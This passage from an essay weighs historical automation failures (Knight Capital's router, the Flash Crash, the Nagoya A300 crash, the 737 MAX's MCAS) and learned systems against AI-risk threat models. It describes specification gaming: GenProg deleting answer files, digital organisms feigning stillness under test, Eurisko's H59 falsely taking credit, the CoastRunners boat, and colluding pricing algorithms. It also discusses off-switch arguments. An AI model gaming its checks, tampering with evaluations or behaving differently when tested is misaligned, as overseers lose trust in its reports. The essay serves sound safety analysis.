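Someone who knew only the outline of that morning might think SMARS was pursuing its own goals. It amassed positions far larger than anyone had authorized, and it kept trading while Knight's technology staff tried to fix it. One attempted fix made it trade even more. It also marked short sales as ordinary sales of shares that Knight owned, which broke a federal rule and could be mistaken for an attempt to hide its trading.

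The strongest apparent evidence of acquisition is the size of Knight's unwanted positions. They came to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit Knight had set on the account that collected trades its systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. But SMARS didn't have to get around the limit, because Knight had never connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, didn't show them the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. SMARS also didn't use the positions for anything. Almost half of them were obligations to buy shares later, presumably because some of the 212 customers were selling and others were buying.

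SMARS's failure to stop is better evidence against a goal than for one. If its goal had been to complete customers' orders, it would have succeeded early on, and every later trade took Knight further from the number of shares the customer had asked for. Bostrom's paperclip maker also fails to stop, but it keeps checking whether it has really finished. In SMARS, a counter did this checking, and Knight had moved it. The version of Power Peg that Knight used before 2003 was closer to having a goal, since it sent child orders until an order was complete and then stopped. Without the counter, the program was less goal-directed, although its continued trading made it look much more ambitious from outside.

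The rule "for each flagged order, keep sending child orders" covers everything Power Peg did. Describing the program as optimizing for something other than profit, such as the number of trades, therefore fails Bennett's condition, even though the description fits.

The fault lasted 45 minutes because people took that long to find and stop it, not because SMARS resisted. The SEC's account doesn't mention SMARS continuing to trade after a command to stop. Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so its staff looked for the problem while the router was still trading. While doing so, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg then handled flagged orders on those servers too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight. The fault would have spread the same way if someone had removed the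 code by accident rather than in an attempt to stop it.

The evidence of concealment is also weak. The SEC listed the mislabeled short sales among the side effects of the runaway orders, and Knight's system had sent 97 messages naming the faulty feature before the trouble began. The case closely resembles a program stuck in a loop because its programmer forgot to record the answer, and it is an ordinary fault for the same reason.

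Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, one trading desk kept using the test data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight responded too narrowly, changing that system and a checklist without considering whether other systems could send out erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. The safeguards Knight lacked included a simple comparison between the orders entering the router and the orders leaving it.

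### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $50,000. The standard account comes from a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before.

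At 2:32 p.m., in a market already volatile and short of buyers, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time." Volume is often high when there are many willing buyers, so the rule probably seemed a reasonable way to avoid flooding the market.

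Much of the early buying came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding large positions for long. They soon sold the contracts on, often to each other. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in a 2016 blog post of the same name, describes a "hot potato" effect. As the fast programs passed the contracts around, trading volume rose, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

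Some simplified arithmetic shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose that other trading accounts for *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the fund's program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the volume in one minute is *V*, the volume in the next is

*B* + 0.09 × *m* × *V*.

If the first buyer keeps each contract, *m* is 1 and volume settles at *B* / 0.91, or about 1.1 times *B*. If each contract changes hands six times, volume settles at *B* / 0.46, or about 2.2 times *B*. The program then sells twice as fast as in the first case, although no more people want to own the contracts. Once *m* exceeds about 11, volume keeps growing. This shows why volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb, though it isn't a model of the crash, because real traders also respond to prices.

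The fast traders had little capacity to absorb the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the accounts they classified as intermediaries, including the high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45 p.m. the fund's program had sold about 35,000. Other firms bought E-minis and simultaneously sold shares or funds that track the same index, which spread the selling to the stock market. At 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.

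An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Some individual stocks kept falling for a few more minutes, partly because the earlier drop had triggered customers' standing instructions to sell. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to another paper titled *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

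### The dispute over the cause

When the staff report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said that "there was no one culprit" and also pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). Five years later, US regulators alleged for the first time that market manipulation had played a part in the crash, according to Fortune (2015).

The CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel before anyone can accept them. According to its complaint, Sarao modified a commonly used trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once, at slightly different prices. As the market moved, the program shifted these orders to keep them at least three or four price steps above the lowest asking price. The orders suggested to other traders that a lot of selling was coming,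 but those traders were unlikely to accept them. The CFTC alleged that Sarao ran the program for more than two hours just before the crash, putting close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The CFTC (2016) announced that he also admitted, in a proposed settlement, to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. But an admission in a settlement isn't strong evidence about what moved an entire market. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he was sentenced to a year's home detention and that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

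Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. Using records of all the visible orders, timed to the millisecond, they found little or no relationship between order imbalances that far from the current price and later price movements. They concluded that the fund's sale and the state of the market that afternoon were enough to explain the fall. They could not rule out that some programs had been looking for signals in those distant orders and had reacted to Sarao's. They also found that reports of trades in a major index fund started arriving late at about the time the crash began, so traders may have been looking at old prices. They could not tell whether this delay helped cause the crash or resulted from it.

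The role of the fund's program is disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately at the best available price. They also cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, the type that trades this way. Analysts can't rerun the events of May 6 as engineers could rerun Ariane's software with its flight data. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts don't have the specifications of the trading programs and can't reproduce the decisions of the people who traded alongside them.

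Sarao's program is the best candidate for deception in either event, whatever its effect on prices, because its whole purpose was to mislead other traders. But the goal and the deception were Sarao's, and the program was his tool. Its orders moved when the price moved, which a short rule about how far to stay from the best price is enough to explain, and Sarao switched it on and off several times on a typical day. If other traders had learned to ignore the fake orders, the program the CFTC described would presumably have kept placing them, while Sarao would have had a reason to try something else.

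### Harm that no program aimed at

The fund's selling program had something like a goal, more so than Power Peg did. It adjusted its pace to the market and was set to finish after selling 75,000 contracts. The fast traders' programs bought and sold to keep their holdings small. Neither kind of program depended on a price collapse. The fund was better off selling at higher prices, but its program did not take price into account.

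Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to price movements during the crash as on the three previous days, while the relationship for slower intermediaries changed. Their data cover groups of accounts, so they can't show what each program was doing, but nothing in them suggests that the fast programs switched to a new strategy when prices fell. Trading behavior that had been harmless the day before may have helped to drain liquidity from the market during the crash.

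A group could have a goal that none of its members has. An ant colony finds food by routes that no single ant has worked out, and pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high are a harder case than the Flash Crash. The test of adaptation applies to groups as well as single machines, and in the Flash Crash the obstacle was the five-second pause. If the programs had together been steering toward lower prices, we would expect them to resume selling after the pause or find another way to push the E-mini down. But the E-mini recovered. The selling did spread to other markets, but the firms that spread it were profiting from price differences between the E-mini and the shares, and they could have made the reverse trades if the E-mini had been rising.

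*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, distinguishes "destabilising dynamics", in which systems adapt to one another and so produce feedback loops, from "emergent agency", in which new goals or capabilities appear only when harmless parts combine. On the evidence available, the Flash Crash is a case of destabilising dynamics. It resembles the disasters that normal accident theory attributes to ordinary interactions in complex, tightly connected systems.

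The crash therefore doesn't count as goal-directed misbehavior, and it doesn't support the claim that machines tend to seek resources or resist correction. It is evidence for a different threat model, in which automated systems cause serious harm without any of them having a harmful goal. The blogger who quoted Bostrom's account thought this was the more useful picture of AI risk and urged readers to replace *The Terminator* with the Flash Crash as their metaphor for it. Bostrom used the crash to show that a program will carry on with an absurd action after any human would have stopped. "The algorithm just does what it does," he wrote. This describes Knight's router even better than the programs of 2010. It is a warning about systems that cannot detect when their instructions have stopped making sense, a defect they can have with or without an instrumental drive.

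More capable software could blur this distinction. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that the programs in the Flash Crash exploited temporary market imbalances, and argues that AI agents could probably do so more flexibly, or might set off instability strategically. An agent that caused a crash because it expected to profit from one would be taking an instrumental step. Its logs might show it trying several ways to move prices and dropping the ones that failed, a process Sarao had to carry out himself.

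## Flight automation that worked against its pilots, 1994 to 2019

In three airliner crashes between 1994 and 2019, pilots tried to move the nose one way while software moved it the other, until the pilots lost control. Few older accidents look more like a machine resisting correction. On China Airlines flight 140, the autopilot raised the nose while the first officer tried to push it down. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, a program called MCAS lowered the nose, stopped when the pilots raised it, and then lowered it again.

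In each case the software acted through the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose by pulling or pushing a control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces along the stabilizer's rear edge. They can also tilt the whole stabilizer, which is called trimming, so that they don't have to hold the column in one position for a long time. But the stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, so if it tilts far enough, even moving the column all the way may not overcome it.

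### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya

On the evening of April 26, 1994, the first officer of flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was flying by hand toward the runway at Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the remaining 100 seconds of the flight from the flight recorders.

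The captain noticed the mistake and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of them turned on both autopilots, perhaps hoping they would help return the plane to the normal descent path. The Commission could not determine which pilot did it. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, pushed the column forward to continue the landing. His push overrode the autopilots' control of the elevators, but they still controlled the stabilizer and in about 18 seconds moved it from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

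The first officer turned the autopilots off 31 seconds after they came on, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had left it. "I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. As the wings met the air at a steeper angle, a separate safety function increased engine thrust to prevent a stall, the loss of lift when this angle becomes too steep. With the stabilizer so far nose-up, the extra thrust raised the nose further. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and asked, "What's the matter with this?" He gave up on landing and added power. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed near the end of the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

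The NTSB (1994), the American accident investigation agency, wrote that the data showed no failure of the engines, flight controls or structure. It warned that pilots might not know that "under some circumstances the autopilot will work against them."

### Did the autopilot resist?

According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the autopilots at Nagoya were commanding both the stabilizer and a smaller control surface from the start. The first officer's push stopped the smaller surface and left the stabilizer free to keep raising the nose. The stabilizer's movement is still the best evidence of adaptation in the accident, because it resembles how a goal-directed system might get around an obstacle.

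The first officer's push also kept the autopilots trimming. An autopilot normally trims when it would otherwise have to hold the elevators away from neutral, for example because passengers have moved forward and made the nose heavier. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission records that Japanese regulators repeated cautions after the crash that if a pilot counteracts the autopilot, it keeps moving the stabilizer to hold the aircraft on its programmed flight path. This rule doesn't depend on the source of the disturbance, so if turbulence had held the nose down as firmly and for as long as the first officer did, the autopilots would presumably have trimmed in the same way.

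Investigators checked this explanation by putting the recorded airspeed, attitude and other flight data into a computer simulation of the trim system. The stabilizer movement it calculated agreed well with the recorded movement. The Commission concluded that the computers had worked as designed. As with the rerun of Ariane's software, this leaves very little to explain by a hidden goal.

The apparent resistance also depended on altitude. The NTSB explained that a push of about 33 pounds on the column would disconnect this type of autopilot above 1,500 feet, but that no push would do so below that height in landing or go-around mode. In February 1991 a crew approaching Moscow in an Airbus A310 had pushed against the autopilot in the same way. The aircraft pitched up sharply and climbed through 1,500 feet, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew didn't know where the stabilizer was, so the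 aircraft pitched up twice more before they regained control. An autopilot protecting its control of the aircraft would have had no reason to disconnect at 1,500 feet, so the threshold makes sense only as a rule that a designer wrote.

The autopilots also switched off as soon as the Nagoya crew disengaged them, 56 seconds before the crash. According to a commentary from the University of Bielefeld, all pilots know how to disconnect an autopilot quickly, but this crew "fought" it for nearly three-quarters of a minute. The captain may not have known it was on, or may have believed he could override it, as he could have on the Boeing 747s he used to fly. Canceling go-around mode with the autopilot on was harder, because the landing-mode button alone wouldn't do it. The pilots first had to select other modes for both direction and height. This difficulty in correcting the automation was a serious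 defect, but the autopilot did nothing to create it.

Each automated function responded to its own measurements, though later events can give the impression that several systems were acting together against the crew. One safety function added thrust in response to the angle of the wings, which made recovery harder. Another, designed to steady the aircraft at low speed, probably moved the stabilizer partway back in the nose-down direction during the final climb, which helped.

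### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the design led to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The new engines were too large to fit under the old wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). During one test maneuver, a tight high-speed turn, pilots pulling on the column felt the resistance slacken, which certification rules did not allow. Boeing added MCAS to trim the nose down automatically in such conditions.

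The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor falsely indicated a steep angle, MCAS had no second reading to compare with it.

According to *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024), MCAS could trim for 10 seconds, stop, and start again 5 seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but only temporarily (Fortune, 2018). MCAS did not record how many times pilots had overridden it.

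On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty sensor. The Aviation Safety Network summary of the recorder data shows the left and right sensors differing by about 20 degrees from takeoff until the end of the recording. A stall warning shook the captain's column for most of the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, which give the wings extra lift for takeoff, the automatic trim moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds to push the nose down. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and the automatic trim started again.

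This continued for several minutes. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer cited in Quartz's *Lion Air's deadly flight was a 13-minute struggle between man and machine*, counted 26 times that MCAS trimmed the nose down and the pilots trimmed it back up. Fortune reported that the aircraft stayed in stable flight, climbing and descending moderately, until about the last 30 seconds. The pilots then seem to have trimmed back less than before, although they were still pulling on the column. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

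Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346. The plane's left sensor had also failed, and MCAS activated four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. By the end, the crew could not counter MCAS with either the column or the electric trim.

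### What MCAS did when pilots opposed it

In outline, the Lion Air flight sounds like a contest in which MCAS kept trying until it found a way to win. Simple arithmetic explains the ending better. Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer *m* degrees nose-down and the pilots then trim it back by *r* degrees. After *n* cycles it is

*n* × (*m* − *r*)

degrees farther nose-down than when it started. If *r* equals *m*, the aircraft can keep flying like this indefinitely. If *m* is 2 and *r* falls to 1, three cycles are enough to move the stabilizer 3 degrees. The dive therefore doesn't require MCAS to have become more forceful or changed tactics. It could do the same thing every time, and the result changed when the pilots' corrections became smaller.

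A system trying to work around the pilots would have had reason to change its behavior, such as the timing of its next command. These accounts contain no evidence that MCAS did. The rule "if the reading is high, trim down; if the pilot trims, pause and check again" explains everything MCAS did in the exchange, so under Bennett's condition, attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the explanation.

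The turbulence test needs care here because MCAS did distinguish the pilots from the weather. It stopped when a pilot pressed a trim switch, which a gust can't do. This was a limited form of deference, the opposite of treating the pilot as an obstacle. It failed because the program stopped taking the correction into account five seconds later. Pulling on the column didn't stop MCAS, because Boeing had built it for moments when a pilot was pulling the nose too high. It would have been of little use if every pull had switched it off.

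The previous night's flight was the clearest test of whether MCAS would resist being shut off. The crew had the same faulty readings on the same aircraft, but they flipped two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim. This stopped MCAS, and they landed safely (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The software did nothing to prevent the disconnection or reverse it.

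The cutout switches were less useful on the Ethiopian flight. After the first crash, Boeing recommended that pilots cut off the electric trim and turn the stabilizer by hand with a wheel. As Dekker and Woods explain, the Ethiopian aircraft was by then moving so fast that the force of the air made turning the wheel impossible. The pilots' only remaining option was to restore the electric trim, which also reactivated MCAS. Even a working off switch can come too late, because it doesn't reverse what the system has already done. The Nagoya crew had the same problem after they turned off their autopilots.

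Boeing announced that the revised MCAS would compare the two sensors, which the original had not done, and turn on only if they agreed. It would respond to a false reading once instead of repeatedly, and would never trim further than a pilot could counteract with the control column. None of these revisions changes the system's goal, and an ordinary design fault explains both crashes.

### Silence and concealment

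Both aircraft gave their crews very little information about what the software was doing. On the A300, a "whooler" sounded when a pilot trimmed the stabilizer continuously by hand, but not when the autopilot did. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that Airbus had originally designed the warning to sound in automatic flight too. British regulators asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command. Two indicators between the pilots' seats showed the stabilizer moving, but the cockpit was dark and the pilots may not have been looking at them.

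Before the Lion Air crash, 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Dekker and Woods add that an alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. Neither the unannounced stabilizer movements nor the missing alert meets the standard for concealment, because neither depended on who might find out.

Some of Boeing's employees come closer to that standard. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a 2013 email warning that if the company emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact." In 2016 Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result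 "catastrophic." Boeing never told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that crews would respond correctly within 3 seconds, according to findings AirInsight reproduced from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Lion Air 610. Boeing denies hiding MCAS and told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described it to regulators and customers as new. The committee's staff agreed that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators but concluded that the company had played it down. On either account, the people involved, unlike the software, had something to gain from MCAS receiving little attention.

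### The right action in the wrong world

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, treat the 737 MAX crashes as examples of a general danger. They take the idea of a literal-minded machine from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about systems that cannot check whether their model of the world matches the real one. Such a system can act correctly according to its model and still cause a disaster. MCAS lowered the nose to prevent a stall, but the aircraft wasn't about to stall.

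They call such automation "strong" when it has the authority to act on its own, and "silent" when people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next. Such automation is also often hard to redirect. A system with less authority would do less damage with the same false information, and an operator who could see the mistake would have more time to correct it.

Dekker and Woods argue that the pattern keeps returning because people treat each accident as a separate design error. This is their reply to the objection that MCAS was simply badly designed and that a second sensor would have fixed it. The history of the A300 supports them. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991 in which crews and automatic systems worked against each other until the stabilizer was far out of position. In June 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would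 let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus did not make the change mandatory, and China Airlines decided to wait until the computers needed repair. The Commission thought the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim at Nagoya. The NTSB noted in 1994 that Boeing's autopilots already disconnected under several kinds of opposing input, but a quarter of a century later Boeing's MCAS kept trimming while pilots pulled against it.

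The theory fits Nagoya less well than the MAX crashes. The A300's sensors were accurate and its autopilots had a correct enough picture of the aircraft, but the selected mode was an instruction to climb and the pilots were trying to land. To cover both cases, the idea of a wrong world has to include what the pilots want. This broader version also covers Ariane 5's steering on false data and many other accidents, so it is more useful as a warning to designers than for distinguishing kinds of failure.

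The Nagoya crash does resemble misaligned goal pursuit in one important way. For 31 seconds the autopilots' behavior was misaligned, and they were dangerous because they were good at their task. The crew would have had a better chance if the trim motor had jammed halfway. In the threat models, which concern harm on a larger scale, a system that works well but pursues the wrong goal also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Checking that every component works correctly would not reveal the problem in either case.

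These systems resemble Russell's coffee robot, but they differ in what would have made them stop. MCAS would have stopped lowering the nose if it had received an accurate sensor reading, and the autopilots would have stopped climbing if the crew had managed to select a different mode. The robot is not acting on a false belief, and understanding human intentions more accurately would only help it choose when to disable the human.

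## Learned systems, 1980s to 2024: gamed objectives and false alarms

Programmers wrote the rules that the Patriot's computer and MCAS followed. For a learned system, people instead write a way to score behavior and a procedure that searches for behavior with a high score. In digital evolution, the computer makes many slightly altered copies of a program, runs them, and copies the best scorers again. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts a program through trial and reward. Nobody has to think of the high-scoring behavior in advance. This makes the methods useful, but it also means that a system can score well on the objective as written while defeating what its designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming.

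On Ariane 5, a number that grew too large for its storage space set off the errors that destroyed the rocket. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar overflow. In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to find software that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied so much force that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so the programs earned perfect scores. Ariane ran into its overflow by accident, but Feldt's procedure kept copying whatever scored well, so once a program had stumbled on the overflow, its descendants were likely to repeat it.

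A more careful score helps, but a theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) suggests a limit. It applies when neither the written score nor the true objective is constant and the system may use any policy, including ones that act partly by chance. In that case, unless the score and the objective rank all policies in the same order, some change of policy raises the score while making the true result worse. As a rough analogy, if two hillsides don't slope in exactly the same direction, some compass direction leads up one and down the other. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change of policy.

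### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields such as number theory, chip design and a game about fleets of ships. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat explains that each concept had a record with labeled slots. The Worth slot held a number rating the concept's value, and the MyCreator slot named whoever had made it. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, all the creator slots held Lenat's name at first, but as Eurisko ran, more and more of them named its own rules.

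Eurisko gave each rule a rating called Worth, which rose when the rule was credited with good discoveries, and it used highly rated rules more often. One of the first rules it produced, H59, soon reached nearly the highest possible Worth. Lenat recalled that he and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what made the rule so good. They eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

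H59 falsified a record, which would be dishonest if an office worker did it, and gained influence over how the program spent its time, which looks like acquisition. But the rule "when a conjecture has high Worth, add the name H59" describes everything it did, so under Bennett's condition there is no reason to say that it wanted credit. If Lenat had cut the link between credit and Worth, H59 would have kept adding its name for no benefit. It also hid nothing, since Lenat could read the record where its name appeared.

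Lenat stored Eurisko's control structure among its concepts so that the program could rewrite it. Self-improvement figures prominently in Omohundro's argument, but Lenat reported that Eurisko's meaningful changes to its control code had "always resulted in bugs." A system can have full access to its own workings and still be too incompetent to benefit from it.

### Organisms that played dead and a program that deleted the answers

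Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studied how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, evolve to withstand frequent mutations. Some mutations made the organisms copy themselves faster, which would have confused the results, so he tried to remove those mutations. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused at every mutation and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

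Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A mutant that performs such a task with probability *q* passes the test with probability 1 − *q* and then gets the benefit a fraction *q* of the time, so any *q* between 0 and 1 lets some faster organisms through. Ofria solved the problem by tracking each organism's ancestry and eliminating, as the experiment ran, any that would have outpaced its ancestors.

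The first organisms came closer to concealment than any of the older machines, because they behaved differently when Ofria tested them. Yet each one followed a rule as simple as "on these inputs, stop copying," and nothing in the account suggests that it represented Ofria, the test or its own elimination. His test removed the organisms that copied themselves quickly during it and spared the rest, so the adaptation happened in the population over many generations. Kenton and colleagues made the same distinction between a training process and the finished program.

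GenProg, which repairs faulty software by digital evolution, once produced behavior that looks like tampering with evidence. In one set of experiments, candidate programs were scored by how closely their output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted all of these files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring function gave full marks to that program and all its peers.

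The first program to delete the files did so because of a chance change to its code. It can't have evolved to do it for the reward, because no earlier program had been rewarded for deleting them. The deletion also gave the program no advantage over its competitors, since they received perfect scores too. GenProg's other exploits fit the usual pattern of specification gaming better. When tests checked only that a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. When the score limited processor time, it produced programs that slept forever.

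### The boat race

OpenAI's boat-racing agent became the standard example of specification gaming in reinforcement learning. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training it on CoastRunners, a game in which most people try to finish a race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

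Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the boat to introduce a more precise account of the problem. A score may be a good guide within some familiar range of behavior, but optimizing it can push a system outside that range, where the system does worse at the true objective. People playing CoastRunners normally race, so their scores presumably reflected how well they raced. Laidlaw proposes letting a system pursue the score while keeping its behavior close to the familiar range.

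The boat showed some adaptation, more than H59 ever did, because it timed its turns to the targets. It is harder to say whether it was pursuing points in general. A good test would have been to remove the three targets from the lagoon and watch the trained agent. An agent pursuing points should have looked for other targets, while one that had merely learned a high-scoring circuit might have kept circling. OpenAI's post doesn't report such a test. The agent acquired nothing beyond what the game allowed, showed no resistance and hid nothing. The AI Incident Database nevertheless includes the race and classifies the intent as "unintentional."

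### Selection without a plan

Selection can keep only behavior that has already occurred and scored well, whereas a planner can choose an action it has never tried because it predicts the result. When the researchers closed GenProg's loopholes by changing its scoring or banning certain behavior, any new trick had to arise by chance before selection could keep it, and GenProg eventually produced properly repaired programs. A planner might search for another loophole as soon as the first one stopped working, without further training.

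The same is true of shutdown. If nobody switches a system off during training, selection can't favor behavior that prevents shutdown. But a planner that understood what the switch did could protect itself the first time someone tried to use it. The off-switch argument is about planners, so evolved programs that deleted files or feigned stillness are weak evidence for it, even if their behavior resembles what it predicts.

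This makes little difference to anyone who suffers the harm. GenProg's target files were gone, whatever caused the deletion. A safety test that dangerous systems pass by going quiet is useless even if none of them understands the test. The skeptic's case is also somewhat weaker because selection can favor a means that serves many ends, at least where people repeatedly test systems and remove the ones that fail. Playing dead, for example, protected any mutation that made an organism copy itself faster, however the mutation worked. Selection could also produce systems that plan. AI agents that have cheated on their assignments since 2025 are harder to classify, because training has shaped them and they can also plan.

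It is hard to judge how common any of this was. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called them a "greatest hits" collection. They thought digital evolution's most common surprise was probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but they did not count the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

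Most of these systems were research projects whose mistakes did little harm. But companies also use learning software to set prices, and economists worry that it could learn to avoid competition without anyone telling it to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated market with two firms. In every period, each firm's algorithm chose one of 15 prices based on both firms' prices in the previous period. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and each algorithm stored a number for each price in each situation, or 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers in total.

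Each number, *Q*, estimated how much profit would follow from charging a given price in a given situation, including later profit. After every period the algorithm replaced the number it had just used with

(1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit now + 0.95 × best *Q* in the next situation).

The learning rate *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and was 0.15 in the main experiment. The factor 0.95 makes future profit count slightly less than current profit. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest *Q*. They had no prior knowledge of the market, no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate.

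Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far profits rose from the competitive level, which counts as 0, toward the level two firms could reach by acting as a monopoly, which counts as 1:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

This ranged from 70 to 90 percent across the learning settings they tried. With *α* at 0.15, it was 85 percent for two firms, 64 percent for three and 56 percent for four.

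High prices alone don't show collusion, since an algorithm might have failed to learn that undercutting its rival would be profitable. To check, the researchers forced one algorithm to lower its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several periods both returned to their old prices. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95 percent of cases, the punishment made the original cut unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both algorithms typically charged even less in the next period before raising their prices again, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back toward a stable price.

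The researchers also trained algorithms without memory, which couldn't punish a price cut, and profits rose only slightly above the competitive level. When the weight on later profit fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell to 16 percent, and up to about 12 percentage points of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. So the punishments had value because of what they led to, which is good evidence of an instrumental step.

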